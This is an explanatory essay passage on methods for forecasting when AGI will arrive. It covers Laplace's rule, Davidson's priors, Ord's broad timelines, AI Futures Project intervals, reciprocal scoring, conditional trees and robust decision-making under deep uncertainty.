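The result has limits. The two earlier views about research effort agreed on every event up to 2046, so twenty years without AGI would not have helped choose between them. The hazard also needn't fall if the views involve steady progress towards a goal. A cathedral that needs 80 years of work is more likely to be finished in its eightieth year than in its tenth, and decades of visible progress towards AGI might similarly raise the chance that AGI arrives in the next year. The calculation above treats the absence of AGI as the only evidence, but a person in 2126 would also know how far research had got.

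### Laplace's rule

The forecaster still needs starting weights, and people have tried several ways to set them with very little information. The oldest is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

on the next trial. Laplace derived it by assuming that, before the trials began, every possible rate of success from 0% to 100% was equally likely. So the rule is also a mixture of views, with infinitely many of them.

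Suppose each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, counts as one failed attempt to build AGI. By 2026 there have been 70, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1),

which gives 74/145 = 51% by 2100.

The answer depends heavily on the starting year. It falls to 28% if we count from 1837, when Charles Babbage described a programmable mechanical computer, and rises to 83% if we count from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. The rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 95% chance of arriving in the first twenty, but nobody who knew the state of the field in 1956 had reason to be that confident.

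### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to repair this fault in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at a given body of evidence. Davidson called his priors semi-informative because they use only basic facts, such as when AI research began and how much effort has gone into it, and leave out what AI systems can do. He replaced Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a probability p that the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

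1 / (1/p + n).

If p is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. For yearly trials, Davidson favoured a p of around 1/300.

| Chance in the first year, p | AGI in the next year | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 51% | 79% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 30% | 62% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 17% | 43% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The table assumes 70 failed years since 1956. Those failures greatly lower the yearly chance if p is 1/2, but they hardly matter if p is 1/1000, because anyone who starts with a chance that low already expects many years of failure.

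Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort or computing power instead of years. By that count, a decade in which researchers multiply their computing power a thousandfold contains many more trials than a decade in which they hardly increase it. Partly for this reason, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, twice what the yearly count gives. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

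The main weakness of these priors has become clearer since 2021. On the yearly count with p at 1/300, five more years without AGI have lowered the chance for the next year from 0.274% to 0.270%. In the same five years, AI systems went from failing at competition mathematics to gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Most people who followed the field became more confident in AGI, but a forecaster who used only the count of failures would have become slightly less confident. Davidson meant the prior as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. It is reasonable for that purpose, but most of the disagreement about AI is over what the other evidence shows.

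He later built a model that does use such evidence. It estimates how much computing power AGI needs and how far automation will speed up research, and with his settings it originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and the efficiency of AI methods have since grown faster than he expected, and updating his model for this gives a median date for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

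### Reference classes

A forecaster can also look at how long people took to build other ambitious technologies. If she assumes that they all had the same constant chance of success each year, she can estimate that chance by dividing the number of successes by the total years of effort, including the years spent on projects that haven't succeeded.

Engineers took 104 years to get from George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft to the Wright brothers' flight, about 7 to get from the discovery of nuclear fission to the atomic bomb, and 13 to read the human genome. They have worked on fusion power for about 75 years without building a commercial plant. These four projects produced three successes in 199 years, a rate of about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 67%.

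The estimate depends on which examples the forecaster chooses. If she dates work on flight from Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of around 1490, the total rises to 508 years and the chance of AGI by 2100 falls to 35%. If she leaves out flight and fusion, the chance exceeds 99%. People also remember inventions better than failed projects, which raises the estimated hazard.

Even a well-chosen reference class would mislead in another way, because its projects differ in difficulty. The easy projects finish early, as the frail die early in Vaupel's population, so those still unfinished after 70 years are mostly hard. AGI is still unfinished after 70 years, so the forecaster should compare it with projects that were also unfinished at that point. In this small sample, those are flight and fusion.

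The probability of AGI by 2100 is 51% under Laplace's rule, 17% under Davidson's preferred yearly prior and 67% under the reference class, and the methods provide no basis for choosing among them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combined several published timeline models by having its staff weight each one by how much they trusted it. This is sensible, but the combined forecast then depends on the staff's judgement, just as the chance of no AGI in 300 years depended on the weight given to the slow view.

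### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the disagreement as his evidence. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), he forecasts when AI will both be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% interval runs from about 2029 (3 years away) to about 2126 (100 years away), with a 10% chance that such AI arrives by the first date and a 90% chance by the second.

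Ord also gives about a 20% chance to the next five years. Together these figures imply a hazard of roughly 7% a year between 2031 and 2038, and an average of 2% a year from then until 2126. If the hazard were constant, a median of 12 years would leave only a 0.3% chance of waiting more than a century. Ord leaves 10%, so he must be giving substantial weight to something like the slow view.

His main argument is about peers, people who are about as well informed and as good at reasoning as oneself. Intelligent people who have studied AI disagree about its timing by decades. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates has to assume that those who disagree with her are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, but between peers that happens half the time. Many of those who disagree also come from different fields and have kinds of knowledge that no single person can judge.

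Ord adds that the experts' own timelines are mostly wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting AGI very soon. But in the forecast Ord describes, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. In 2023 he, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable way to make a forecast.

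As a simplified example of such an average, suppose three peers each expect a constant hazard, with medians 5, 15 and 45 years away. With equal weights, the combined median is about 13 years away and the 80% interval runs from 1.6 to 83 years. By year 83, 93% of the remaining probability comes from the peer with the latest median. If the forecaster decided that this person wasn't a peer and left him out, the upper end of the interval would drop to about 36 years.

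### Objections to the argument from peers

Disagreement among peers is a reason to broaden a timeline. The most serious difficulty, as the example suggests, is that the forecaster still has to choose whom to count and how much weight to give them, and the far end of her range depends on those choices. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland draw a different conclusion from the same disagreement. They point out that the experts are nowhere near a consensus and that most don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive, so they consider it important to build their own forecast. If many of the people who disagree are guessing, their answers give a better-informed forecaster little reason to change her estimate.

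This objection is a good argument against weighting every published expert equally, but it applies less to Ord's three forecasters, who had all studied the question closely and still gave medians many years apart.

Part of the disagreement may also be only apparent. Ord notes that people define advanced AI differently, so their combined dates can span a wide range even if each person is sure of their own. He also thinks that some people are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both statements are true on Ord's distribution. The more the disagreement shrinks once people define their terms, the less it supports a wide range.

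On the other hand, the range of expert opinion can be too narrow. Ord's argument gives a minimum width for the timeline of someone who respects her peers. Shared errors or possibilities nobody has considered would be reasons to make it wider.

### The AI Futures intervals

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a detailed model of AI research, and their timelines are also very wide. In December 2025 Lifland forecast when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI, would arrive. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. This implies that, if it hasn't already arrived, its chance of arriving is about 12% a year between mid-2027 and mid-2032, and only 3% a year, on average, from then until 2085.

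The intervals are wider for superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. The authors show their percentiles for it in charts, and the figures below come from one reader's account of the January 2026 charts.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 90% chance by | Years between |
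|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Automated Coder | 2027 | 2085 | 58 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 2029 | 2126 | 97 |
| Lifland, superintelligence | 2028 | 2165 | 137 |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | 2027 | 2195 | 168 |

The 10% dates fall within two years of one another, but the 90% dates are up to 110 years apart. Some of that gap arises because the forecasts are for different events. In many of the model's simulations, AI systems that have taken over AI research improve themselves to superintelligence within months, but in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. Lifland gives only a 60% chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within three years. Still, Kokotajlo, who expects AGI earliest, has the widest interval of all.

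The model can't be the main reason to believe the later dates. Lifland's version put the 90% date for an Automated Coder at 2062, and he moved it to 2085 by judgement. He also moved his median later, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI developers might run short of data. In a footnote, the authors suggest that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, and say they would never confidently extend theirs for thirty years. Under a formula in the spirit of Laplace's rule, a trend of age T has a T / (T + m) chance of lasting m more years. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 50% chance of lasting seven more years but only a 19% chance of lasting thirty.

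Some evidence supports such wide ranges. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024, then to 2035 by January 2026. A forecaster whose best guess has moved by decades in a few years should expect that it may do so again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

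These intervals may also rest on different assumptions from Ord's. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, governments slowing it down. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point because some forecasters had made that assumption while others had not thought much about it. A forecast without this assumption needs to put more weight on late dates to allow for a possible ban.

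In the same update, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he got similar dates for an Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI can do, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. But all three feed into one model, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability left for later dates.

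### Giving a range of probabilities

If the evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give the slow view, a forecaster can use a range of weights and report the lowest and highest probabilities that result. Philosophers and statisticians call these imprecise probabilities, and Peter Walley set out much of the mathematics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

Suppose she thinks that any weight from 2% to 30% on the slow view would be reasonable. The chance of AGI within ten years is then between 18% and 25%. The chance of no AGI within 300 years is between 1.5% and 22%, so the top of the range is about fifteen times the bottom. These ranges seem a fair description of what she knows. A single figure of 7.4% would look as reliable as her ten-year forecast, although it could easily be several times too high or too low.

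Imprecise probabilities have drawbacks. The forecaster has to choose the ends of the range, and she may have no better reason for 2% and 30% than she had for 10%. New evidence can also widen the range. After a century without AGI, a starting weight of 2% on the slow view becomes 27% and a starting weight of 30% becomes 89%, so the range grows from 28 percentage points to 62. The two ends come together only much later, and both are above 99% after 300 years.

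A forecaster who tries to avoid this by allowing every starting weight between 0% and 100% never learns anything. However long AGI takes to arrive, the slow view remains improbable if its starting weight was close enough to 0%, and nearly certain if it was close enough to 100%.

Many people who favour precise probabilities object that a person has to act even if she gives only a range. If she funds a project that is worthwhile only when the chance of no AGI exceeds 5%, she is acting as though it does. A defender of ranges can agree but reply that she may have chosen out of caution or habit, so her choice need not reveal a hidden belief.

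### Giving no number at all

The economist John Maynard Keynes went further in 1937, writing that there was no scientific way to calculate a probability for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. He concluded, "We simply do not know." Deutsch's view of prophecy implies that forecasters should say the same about AGI. They could do so by giving probabilities up to some date and then a single figure for "later or never", without dividing that figure among the decades. The AI Impacts respondents who received fixed dates did roughly this, and the analysts divided up the remaining probability.

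Choosing where to stop is again a matter of judgement. Under the AI Futures rule of thumb, a forecaster would stop extrapolating a young trend within a decade or so, while one who relies on the whole history of AI research might continue until the end of the century.

A forecaster who stops at a certain date still limits what she can believe about later ones, because the chance that AGI has arrived can't fall over time. If she gives 60% by 2065 and stops there, her probability for 2100 must be between 60% and 100%, and so must her probability for 2300. A planner who needs a narrower range for 2100 needs reasons to believe or reject the slow view.

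## Checking and using forecasts that will not resolve for decades

Planners deciding how much weight to give the view that AI will develop slowly can't wait until 2100 to see who was right. Researchers have looked for ways to check distant forecasts sooner, either by comparing forecasters with one another or by finding near-term events that give evidence about the distant outcome. Planners can also choose policies that work tolerably well whenever AGI arrives.

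Scoring forecasts does little to make forecasters careful if the scores come decades later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 prize paid in 75 years is worth about $2.60 today. If an extra hour of research raised a forecaster's chance of winning by ten percentage points, that hour would be worth about 26 cents to her today. She will probably also be dead or retired when the score comes, so she has little reputation at stake, and she can't learn from her mistakes in the meantime.

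In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose adding scores based on other people's judgements to the usual scores based on events. They argue this would be worth doing even if it improved only plans one to five years ahead.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, replace the missing outcome with another group's forecast:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
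2. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of the other team.
3. The organisers pay her more the closer she comes to that median.

Contests that reward forecasters for matching one another's answers can pay within weeks, even if the question is about 2100. According to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

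People can also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They can win with any of these answers if they all choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The argument still depends on careful modelling leading everyone to the same figure.

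The method did well in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 they forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and told one that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide the winners. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

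| Basis for the prize | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| What happened | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 |
| What happened (17 superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

On another measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people who aimed at the superforecasters' answers did slightly worse than those who aimed at the outcome (−0.51 against −0.61), but both groups beat the lottery group. So reciprocal scoring seems to motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when the question is a few weeks ahead. But good forecasters' answers about next month's oil price are usually near the truth, so predicting their answers is much like predicting the price, and nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about 2100.

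### How reciprocal scoring rewards a shared error

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. She picks the forecast f that minimises

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²,

where θ is the truth, m is the average of the others' forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right and π is how much the prize matters. Her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes about θ and what she expects of m:

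f = (αθ + πm) / (α + π).

The model assumes that each person's information is scattered evenly around the truth, so her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at the others' average, and she can report it honestly. But if everyone's information shares an error, a larger prize won't correct it.

A forecaster who notices the shared error has a reason to hide it. Suppose she thinks the right median date for AGI is 2090 but expects everyone else to say 2050. If the prize for matching the others matters nine times as much to her as giving the right date, her best answer is (2090 + 9 × 2050) / 10 = 2054. The organisers would see close agreement and never learn that one person had found the mistake.

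Karger and colleagues' second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be inaccurate. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Working separately, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. The true figure was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so the miss was moderate. Still, if the other team's median was close to 280,000, a forecaster who correctly answered 379,000 would have earned less than one who answered 280,000.

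Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

Private information causes a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it if she expects the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with an unpublished result inside an AI company, because outsiders can't find it.

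Reciprocal scoring can get people to work hard on a distant question, but it can't show that they answered it well. The organisers can discourage laziness by requiring people to contribute to team discussions, and cheating by keeping the teams anonymous. To prevent bias, Karger and colleagues rely on recruiting forecasters with strong records, but those records come from short-range questions, so using them to support a forecast about 2100 assumes that short-range skill carries over.

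### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram of events in which each event changes the probability of later ones, ending with the distant outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used such diagrams to find near-term questions about the risk of human extinction from AI:

1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100.
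2. Each person named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change this probability. Usually they chose one event for an early date such as 2030 and then others for later dates.
3. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how informative each question was.

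The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. A question's value is the share of this uncertainty that its answer should remove on average.

For example, take a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100. She thinks there is a 25% chance that AI systems will be doing most AI research by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 95% if they were. Her two possible future forecasts have to average 80%, so she must lower it to 75% if they aren't. The entropies of 80%, 95% and 75% are 0.722, 0.286 and 0.811. After learning the answer, her average uncertainty would be

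(0.25 × 0.286) + (0.75 × 0.811) = 0.680,

so the question removes (0.722 − 0.680) / 0.722 = 5.8% of her uncertainty. An event with only a 1% chance would remove about 0.4%, even if it would raise her forecast to 99%. Dramatic events are poor questions if they almost certainly won't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular ones from two forecasting websites. Their questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Those for 2050–2070 were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been chance. Their best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Learning the answer should remove about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3%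 for the best popular question.

Even the best question for 2030 therefore leaves more than 96% of the uncertainty in place. Its score depended heavily on one person's strong opinion, and for every question in the study at least one respondent learned little or nothing from the answer. The eight superforecasters who rated the final questions had also helped to choose most of them from the original 75, whereas the researchers picked the website questions mainly for their popularity. The comparison is a fair test of the whole procedure, since choosing the best questions is part of it, but it doesn't show that interviews alone produce better questions. The procedure also takes a lot of work.

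A more basic limitation is that these values depend on what people say they would conclude. In the earlier collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, a typical worried participant reversed the direction of an update after thinking about it longer. If forecasters share a mistaken belief that some event is irrelevant, a question about it will score close to zero. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted. That would show whether they know their own reasoning, but not whether it is right.

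Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction by 2100 alongside four of the most informative earlier questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a related method suggested by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock. Planners imagine several futures, then write a cluster of short-range questions for each that would give early signs of which one is emerging. For AI, one cluster might be based on the view that more computing power will be enough to reach AGI, and another on the view that AGI needs new ideas.

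### What a long-range forecast should report

Besides the clear wording, stated probabilities and simple baseline that Muehlhauser found missing from many old forecasts, a forecast that reaches past mid-century should come with

- the assumptions it depends on, and whether the probability holds only if they are true;
- the last date for which there is evidence, such as the longest horizon at which anyone has scored similar forecasts;
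- a separate probability for each worldview, with the number of people who hold it.

McCaslin and colleagues' question about extinction shows how this might look.

| What to report | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 |
| Assumptions | None stated, so answers should allow for bans, wars and stalled research |
| Longest test of similar forecasts | About 3 years for AI, 25 years for world politics |
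| Worried experts (11 people) | 16.8% on average |
| Sceptical superforecasters (8 people) | 0.25% on average |

AI forecasts have been tested only about three years ahead, and forecasts of world politics only 25 years ahead. Counting from 2023, those periods end in about 2026 and in 2048, so the probability for 2100 concerns a date more than fifty years beyond the longer one.

Averaging all nineteen answers gives about 10%, which describes neither group. The average also depends on whom the researchers recruited. Twice as many superforecasters with the same opinion would lower it to 7% without adding any new information about AI. The groups differ in both profession and worldview, so the gap between them can't show which matters more.

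The LEAP survey could report AGI dates in the same way. Its organisers could ask panelists whether present methods will be enough to reach AGI, then publish separate timelines for those who say yes and those who say no. Readers with an opinion on that question would know which timeline to use.

### Choosing a policy without a trusted date

Some decisions can be made without settling when a forecast event will happen. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

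Their method, robust decision-making, is a way to find a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Planners list what they can't control, what they can do, how the two together produce results, and how they will judge those results. A computer then runs hundreds to millions of combinations and searches for those where a favoured policy fails. The planners revise the policy and run the search again.

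A small version might compare two ways for a government to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. It could build a full income scheme now, or pass the law now and expand the scheme only as jobs disappear. The costs below are invented and include the harm to workers who get help too late. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the better of the two policies in the same future.

| Cost in £ billion | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2090 | No AGI | Largest regret |
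|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 20 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Build in stages | 35 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

Building in stages costs at most £15 billion more, which happens if AGI comes early, whereas building everything now could waste £70 billion.

A government that prefers to use probabilities still needs only a rough estimate of how likely early AGI is. If AGI will arrive either early or in 2090, building everything now has the lower expected cost when early AGI is more than 67% likely. If AGI will arrive either early or never, the threshold is 82%. A government that puts early AGI below 67% can therefore choose to build in stages without deciding how to divide the remaining probability between "late" and "never". The typical LEAP expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, which would be well below both thresholds.

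The government still has to judge which futures to include in the table. Suppose a critic adds a case in which AGI arrives in 2028 without warning, and building everything now costs £50 billion while building in stages costs £200 billion. The largest regret from building in stages becomes £150 billion, so building everything now looks safer. The government has to decide whether this case is plausible enough to include, which is much like deciding how much weight to give an unlikely view. The table at least shows which belief the building decision depends on.

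Lempert and colleagues found no robust fixed policy in their own example, about economic growth and the environment, so they turned to policies that change as new information arrives. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a "safety valve" for climate policy that secures emissions cuts but keeps them from becoming too expensive. Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of AGI dates has a similar aim. Such policies need warning signs that appear early enough to act on. The staged scheme, for example, would expand too late if AGI came with no warning. Conditional trees are one way to look for these signs.

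### When large stakes outweigh falling accuracy

A forecast can be unreliable and still matter if enough depends on it. In "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt ask whether people can forecast how their actions will affect the very distant future. According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, a forum essay responding to the chapter, they find that near-term forecasts can be informative but become less reliable when conditions change. The essay connects this finding to Vivalt's earlier research on programmes to improve people's welfare, in which results from one place were a poor guide to results in another.

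The essay gives no rate of decline from the chapter, but it offers a model of its own. If a forecast's reliability falls by a fraction k each year and the stakes grow by a fraction g, the value of acting on a forecast h years ahead is proportional to

e^(−kh) × e^(gh) = e^((g − k)h).

If the stakes grow at a faster rate (g) than reliability falls (k), acting on a forecast is worth more the further ahead it is. With stakes growing at 3% a year and reliability falling at 2%, acting on a forecast 100 years ahead is worth 2.7 times as much as acting on one about today. If reliability falls at 5%, it is worth only 0.14 times as much. If stakes grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the fall in reliability always outweighs their growth eventually. With k at 5%, the value of acting then peaks for forecasts 20 years ahead.

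These rates are the essay's assumptions, but Tetlock's 25-year study allows a rough comparison. We can measure reliability as the share of error that forecasters removed relative to always predicting the true frequency. For borders, it fell from about 33% at five years to 12% at 25, or roughly 5% a year. For specialists on nuclear proliferation, it fell from about 67% at ten years to 50% at 25, or roughly 2% a year. The calculation uses rounded scores and only two horizons per topic, but it suggests that the same growth in stakes could justify acting on distant forecasts in one field and not in another. Nobody has the data to estimate k for AI.

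The other half of the comparison, the growth in stakes, is just as uncertain. The claim that stakes will grow by 3% a year for a century is itself a long-range forecast, and it may be no more reliable than the one it is meant to support. The model also treats reliability and stakes as unrelated. The essay accepts that if the most important outcomes are the hardest to predict, the model will overstate the value of acting on them. A planner with almost no forecasting skill also can't tell whether her action will help or do harm, and higher stakes make a mistake worse. The essay therefore favours commitments that can be reversed and actions that look beneficial on many different views.

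The philosopher David Thorstad defines longtermism as the thesis that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. In *The scope of longtermism* (2021), he argues that this class may be smaller than many longtermists suppose. The income scheme is probably outside it, because most of the scheme's costs and benefits fall within this century. A government can therefore choose between the two versions without a forecast for 2300.
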